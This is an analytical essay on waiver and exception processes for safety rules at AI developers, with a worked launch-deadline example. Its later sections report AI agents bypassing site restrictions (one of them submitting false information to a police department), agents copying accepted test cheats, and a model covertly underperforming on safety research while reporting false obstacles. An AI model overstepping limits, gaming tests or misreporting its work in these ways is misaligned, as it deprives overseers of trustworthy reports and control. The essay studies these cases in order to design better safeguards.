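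California's SB 53 allows a company to rewrite its safety framework but gives it no way to ask for an exception. If Anthropic had needed three days beyond its testing deadline under a framework covered by SB 53, it would have had to change the deadline first or break the law. This gives companies a reason to commit to very little in their frameworks.

A developer can also write one document to comply with the law and another for its own use. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves SB 53's requirements to separate documents, and Anthropic (2026) lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside it. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU in May 2026, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi sees Anthropic's two documents as a sign that companies will submit one version to regulators and keep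 another "for real".

The separation has an innocent explanation, since the laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways and a legal document has to match them. But it may also let a company depart from its better-known policy without breaking the law, as long as it keeps to the legal document and does not mislead anyone. A developer that wanted strict rules in the legal document could include a procedure for exceptions there. An exception that followed the procedure would probably count as complying with the framework.

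## Building an exceptions process inside an AI developer

No AI developer appears to have published an internal system for granting waivers from its safety rules. Any description of one is therefore largely a proposal, based on what armed forces and hazardous industries do. But after several security incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described decisions that come close to granting exceptions.

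### What developers already do

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to an incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the halted work item by item to decide what could safely resume. Some of it restarted under new controls, and the rest had to wait for changes. OpenAI did not say who made these decisions or give any approval an end date.

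By default, outside organisations must test the hacking skills of Anthropic's unreleased models without internet access. For tests that need access, Anthropic promises in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds. The exception has a condition, but again no named approver or expiry date.

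An unmanaged departure from a safety rule had worse results. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* traces the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filter to a software switch that turned off both blocking and logging. The switch was for internal use only, but it also applied to platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors gave feedback on models. When Anthropic finally searched the 133 million exchanges, it found no clear misuse.

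The switch was in effect an exemption with no owner, end date or register entry. If it had turned off automatically after 30 days, someone would have had to ask for it again and explain who was using it.

### What transfers from aviation and industry

Named risk owners, end dates, independent approval and a register would all work in an AI company, and end dates and the register should work better there than in a squadron. A software permission can expire automatically, while a helicopter can still be flown after its waiver runs out. A chemical plant's register lists only the departures that somebody requested, but a developer can look for others by scanning its systems every night for disabled filters and unusual permissions and comparing the results with its register. Anything the scan finds that isn't in the register is either a mistake or an unauthorised departure.

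An approver at an AI developer cannot do the risk calculation that the helicopter's duty holder did. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that airliner designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. He argues that no such figure would make sense for advanced AI, because there are no accident records, nobody knows all the ways it could fail, and the systems keep changing. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

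Navaie keeps the principle behind the aviation figure, that evidence should be stronger when a failure would be more serious and harder to reverse. An approver can apply this principle without estimating a probability, by asking what the worst outcome is, whether the company could undo it and how many working barriers would remain.

A British military exemption may run for the rest of an aircraft's life, but an AI developer may change a model's tools within weeks. Each exception should therefore name the version of the model, tools and safeguards it covers, and end when any of them changes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that AI safety frameworks also have to prepare for capabilities that do not exist yet. Airlines list acceptable departures from their rules far in advance, but rule owners at an AI developer will find that hard.

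Commercial competition makes a company more willing to approve exceptions to its safety rules. Leaving the decision to the chief executive does not solve this, because the company would bear only part of the loss from a disaster.

That is the argument for an outside regulator, but none grants exceptions to AI developers' own rules. The nearest substitutes are weak. Zvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to demand an outside review of the August 2026 risk report. METR reviews these reports and recommends changes, such as the larger staff surveys it asked for in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, but it cannot refuse permission for anything. A developer could give an independent board committee a veto over exceptions that might cause irreversible harm, and let an outside reviewer read the whole register in confidence.

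Zvi also makes a good case for allowing exceptions. He argues that a company that can never loosen a rule will never write a strict one. But he wants a much higher bar for loosening rules when a release is pending. A waiver meets both demands because it allows an exception while leaving the strict rule in place.

### The case for and against the comparison

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that people and AI systems doing high-risk work must together form a high-reliability organisation, like the aircraft carriers that the Berkeley group studied, and that an organisation that cannot reach this standard should not use the technology. He cited police in South Wales, whose face-recognition system correctly picked out 234 wanted people at 15 events but raised 2,451 false alarms. Staff with time to check each alarm could cope with that,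 but an officer who had the same software in a body camera and faced someone who might be armed could not.

Kroll and colleagues argue that accident research applies to AI even though the technology is new. They say organisational problems largely cause disasters, and that software companies have the same problems, such as constant rush, bad incentives and unclear responsibility. Anthropic's forgotten switch supports their argument, since a chemical plant could lose track of a disabled alarm in much the same way.

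The main argument against the comparison is that carriers and control centres repeat similar operations every day and see most mistakes quickly. A researcher trying a new training method does neither, and nobody can drill a crew for a procedure that has never existed. Companies that import expensive routines anyway may perform them only for show. Kroll and colleagues, who favour learning from other industries, also warn about such symbolic compliance.

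Critics of drawing lessons for AI from nuclear history also argue that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, comes largely from private companies and changes quickly, and that people disagree about its dangers. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw such lessons, Hatz (2025) answers that a comparison can be useful without a close match, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson.

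Several of these objections matter much more for treaties than for a company's internal procedures. AI is hard for an arms inspector to detect, but a developer's safety office knows where its own models are. Fast change is a problem for both. The comparison is probably most useful for work a developer does repeatedly, such as testing, releasing and granting access to models, and least useful for research on systems that nobody has built before.

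### A five-day test and a launch in three days

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can work on a computer for hours without help. The developer's rules say that testers must first give the model 600 long tasks, and trained reviewers must read the record of each one. The reviewers look for serious breaches, such as using an account without permission, and one confirmed breach stops the release. The developer has 15 reviewers, who each read one record an hour for eight hours a day. Reading all the records takes 600 ÷ (15 × 8) = 5 days, but the final version of the model arrived late and the launch is three days away.

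The product manager applies for an exception. The rule owner is the head of evaluations, whose pay does not depend on launches. The risk owner is the chief executive, because nobody more junior answers for the whole company. Both owners must sign before the company takes any added risk. OpenAI's arrangement is weaker because its leadership can reject its safety group's advice, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

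A faster test is equivalent to the original only if it would catch the same breaches. Stopping each task halfway would save time but miss whatever goes wrong later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model's persistence on long tasks gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and that existing tests had missed some of its failures.

Reusing the previous model's results would be no better. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX needed little further scrutiny because it had worked in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and fatal crashes followed.

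Adding reviewers would be a real equivalent. Suppose eleven people elsewhere in the company have done this job before. They first spend two hours each on old records that contain known breaches, to show that they find as many breaches as the regular team does. Over three eight-hour days, 26 reviewers have 26 × 8 × 3 = 624 hours, and the check uses 22 of those hours. That leaves time for 602 records, which is just enough.

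**A limited release under a waiver.** The regular team could read 360 records before the launch and the other 240 in the two days after. If the model commits a serious breach in one task out of 200, it has a 16 per cent chance of getting through 360 tasks without one (0.995³⁶⁰), compared with 5 per cent for all 600. Launching early would make the company about three times as likely to release such a model.

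The company could limit the harm by releasing the model to 2,000 customers first. If each customer gives it five tasks a day, it will do 20,000 tasks in two days and, at that rate, cause about 100 breaches. The waiver is acceptable only if those breaches can do little damage, so the model should work on copies of the customers' files, without live internet access or real accounts. The customers should know that the test is unfinished and agree to take part, since they would bear some of the risk.

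The register also shows that the team watching for dangerous behaviour already has a waiver to keep only one person on call overnight until Monday. The limited release depends on that team, so the rule owner would require a second person.

**Delay.** The company could launch two days late, when the test is complete. OpenAI accepted a longer delay for a similar reason when it held back a large training run for future versions of its Astra model. It restarted the run on 28 August 2026, once new safety and security requirements were in place. A delay loses sales and may let a rival announce first. If the new model repairs a dangerous fault in the old one, a delay can also leave users exposed to that fault for longer.

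| | Equivalent test | Limited release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The extra reviewers find known breaches as reliably as the regular team | 360 clean records, a monitor that works in trials, and a need that cannot wait | The ordinary test |
| Signatures | Rule owner | Rule owner and chief executive, with the customers' agreement | Product manager, to record the new date |
| Conditions | Reviewers read all 600 records, and a doubtful one counts as a breach until someone clears it | Named customers, copied files, no live internet, two people on call | The launch waits for the result |
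| Expiry | After this release | End of the fifth day, or the first confirmed breach | None, because the rule applies throughout |

The rule owner approves the equivalent test and refuses the waiver, because a launch date is not an urgent need. The owner might have granted the waiver if some customers had needed the model to repair a security flaw that attackers were already using, but then only those customers should have received it early.

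On the third afternoon, a reviewer cannot tell whether the model had permission to use an account in one of the tasks, and everyone hopes it did. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, which left the exercises in use for longer. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The developer's condition also requires a pause when a doubt can't be resolved, so the company holds the launch overnight. In the morning, a second reviewer finds that the task's instructions did allow the account, and the company releases the model a day late.

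The rule owner then closes the entry in the register, noting the delay and its cause, and asks why the schedule left three days for a five-day test. If this is the third such request in a year, the company needs more reviewers or a better schedule. If the larger team works well again next time, the rule owner can add it to the rule as an accepted method, so that nobody has to request an exception to use it.

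### When an AI agent cannot finish within the rules

AI agents, models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, now do much of the work at an AI developer. Loose-tight control looks like a natural way to manage them.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by government agencies, during evaluations and internal work. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that in most cases a model could not finish a task as given, and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the real-world harm minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the cut-off will last until the company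 can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

To make a limit fixed, the company therefore has to control what the agent can access, not just write the limit into its instructions. Written prohibitions also have gaps. In one case, the instructions prohibited several actions on websites but did not mention submitting forms, and a model sent false information to a police department.

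Some of the fault lies in the tasks. US Army officers who could not complete all their training reported that they had, and an AI agent given an impossible task may also look for another way to satisfy the request. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm beforehand that each task is solvable, and it is removing or repairing training exercises that rewarded workarounds. Managers could go further by treating it as a success when an agent stops and explains why.

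AI agents should not be allowed, as pilots are, to depart from a rule in an emergency and explain later, because that permission depends on prompt and honest reporting. The police department complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the false submission. Anthropic also ran a separate search for earlier incidents, and only in August found one that had occurred in January 2026.

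An agent may also misjudge whether a limit applies. In earlier incidents, Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, and it suspects that they then explained away signs that they were on the real internet. A person should therefore decide whether a task is only an exercise or whether a rule is irrelevant.

### How an accepted cheat spreads

Agents that share their work can also pick up departures from the rules from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and a correct program would fail it. The honest options were to submit the correct program anyway or to report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code merely to get past the test.

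Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 94 per cent of agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance only reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Rejecting cheats from the start worked better. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that saw them still cheated.

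A warning from an honest teammate helped much less once the system had accepted the cheat. After the warning, 82 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had been accepted, compared with 20 per cent when it carried no label. Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The agents also copied forbidden cheats, so nobody knows whether authorised exceptions would spread in the same way. They plausibly could, because an agent that sees only the accepted result cannot tell that the exception was granted to someone else.

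The precautions take little effort. A company can show an exception only to the agent it covers and state the limits alongside it. If the company approves something by mistake, it should remove the work from the shared record, because adding a correction leaves most of the problem in place, and replace the agents that saw it. On a new problem, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again. When a fresh agent took over with the first one's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, compared with 32 per cent among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record.

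The company also needs to fix the faulty test. When Vaid added a note that the test was wrong, copying fell from 86 to 44 per cent in one model, but only from 95 to 81 per cent in another.

### Poor work that an agent does not disclose

An agent can also depart from a task by quietly doing less of it. Zvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 account of its own model doing this. Researchers had noticed Astra adding unnecessary steps to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, and it completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work looked like safety research and about 16 per cent when it looked like research on making models more capable. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misaligned in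 most of the sessions that researchers had noticed.

*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the gap shrank from 6 percentage points to 0.75 when OpenAI left out every run in which the model's reasoning showed even a brief ethical doubt. The company found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. It also found that one automated grader used in training had scored quiet underperformance above both open refusal and complete work, though it could not show that this was the cause.

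An agent that reports "this cannot be done" is in effect asking to be excused from delivering the result. A manager should ask for evidence, as the US Navy does when a welder says a joint is sound. If an agent says a server refused access, the developer can check the server's log. The developer can also give a sample of failed tasks to a different model. One OpenAI researcher's project made no progress for days with Astra, then moved quickly after a change of model.

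Such checks are becoming more necessary. According to OpenAI's safety report, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company's next models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. An agent's request for an exception for its own work may therefore omit the most important fact.

General instructions do not solve the problem. When OpenAI told Astra to be careful, the gap between the two kinds of research grew by half. A better rule would let the agent refuse openly, require it to list what it left undone, and ensure that training never scores a hidden omission above an honest refusal.

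### Who approves an agent's request

The resin plant's rule for tanker deliveries is a reasonable starting point. Any agent may stop its own task, but only a person may let it go beyond a limit. Dietterich went further and proposed AI systems that halt operations when they detect overconfidence or complacency in the human team. That would be risky with a model like Astra, which might halt safety tests that people need. Each stop should therefore alert someone who can restart the work.

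The number of requests is a practical difficulty. If 1,000 agents each make two requests a day and a person needs three minutes to review each one, review takes 100 hours a day, or about 13 people working full time. Those people would probably soon approve requests without reading them. A second AI model could reject the obviously bad requests, as Vaid's reviewer did, but it might share the first model's blind spots, so its approval should not count as an independent signature.

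Airlines faced a similar problem with small faults and settled most cases in advance through the minimum equipment list. A developer could do the same for its agents. For example, the list could allow an agent to use a named backup for 24 hours if a test server is down, with the same access limits. The software would check the condition, grant the permission, record it and withdraw it on time. If the list covered 95 per cent of the 2,000 daily requests, 100 would remain, and one person could read them properly in five hours.
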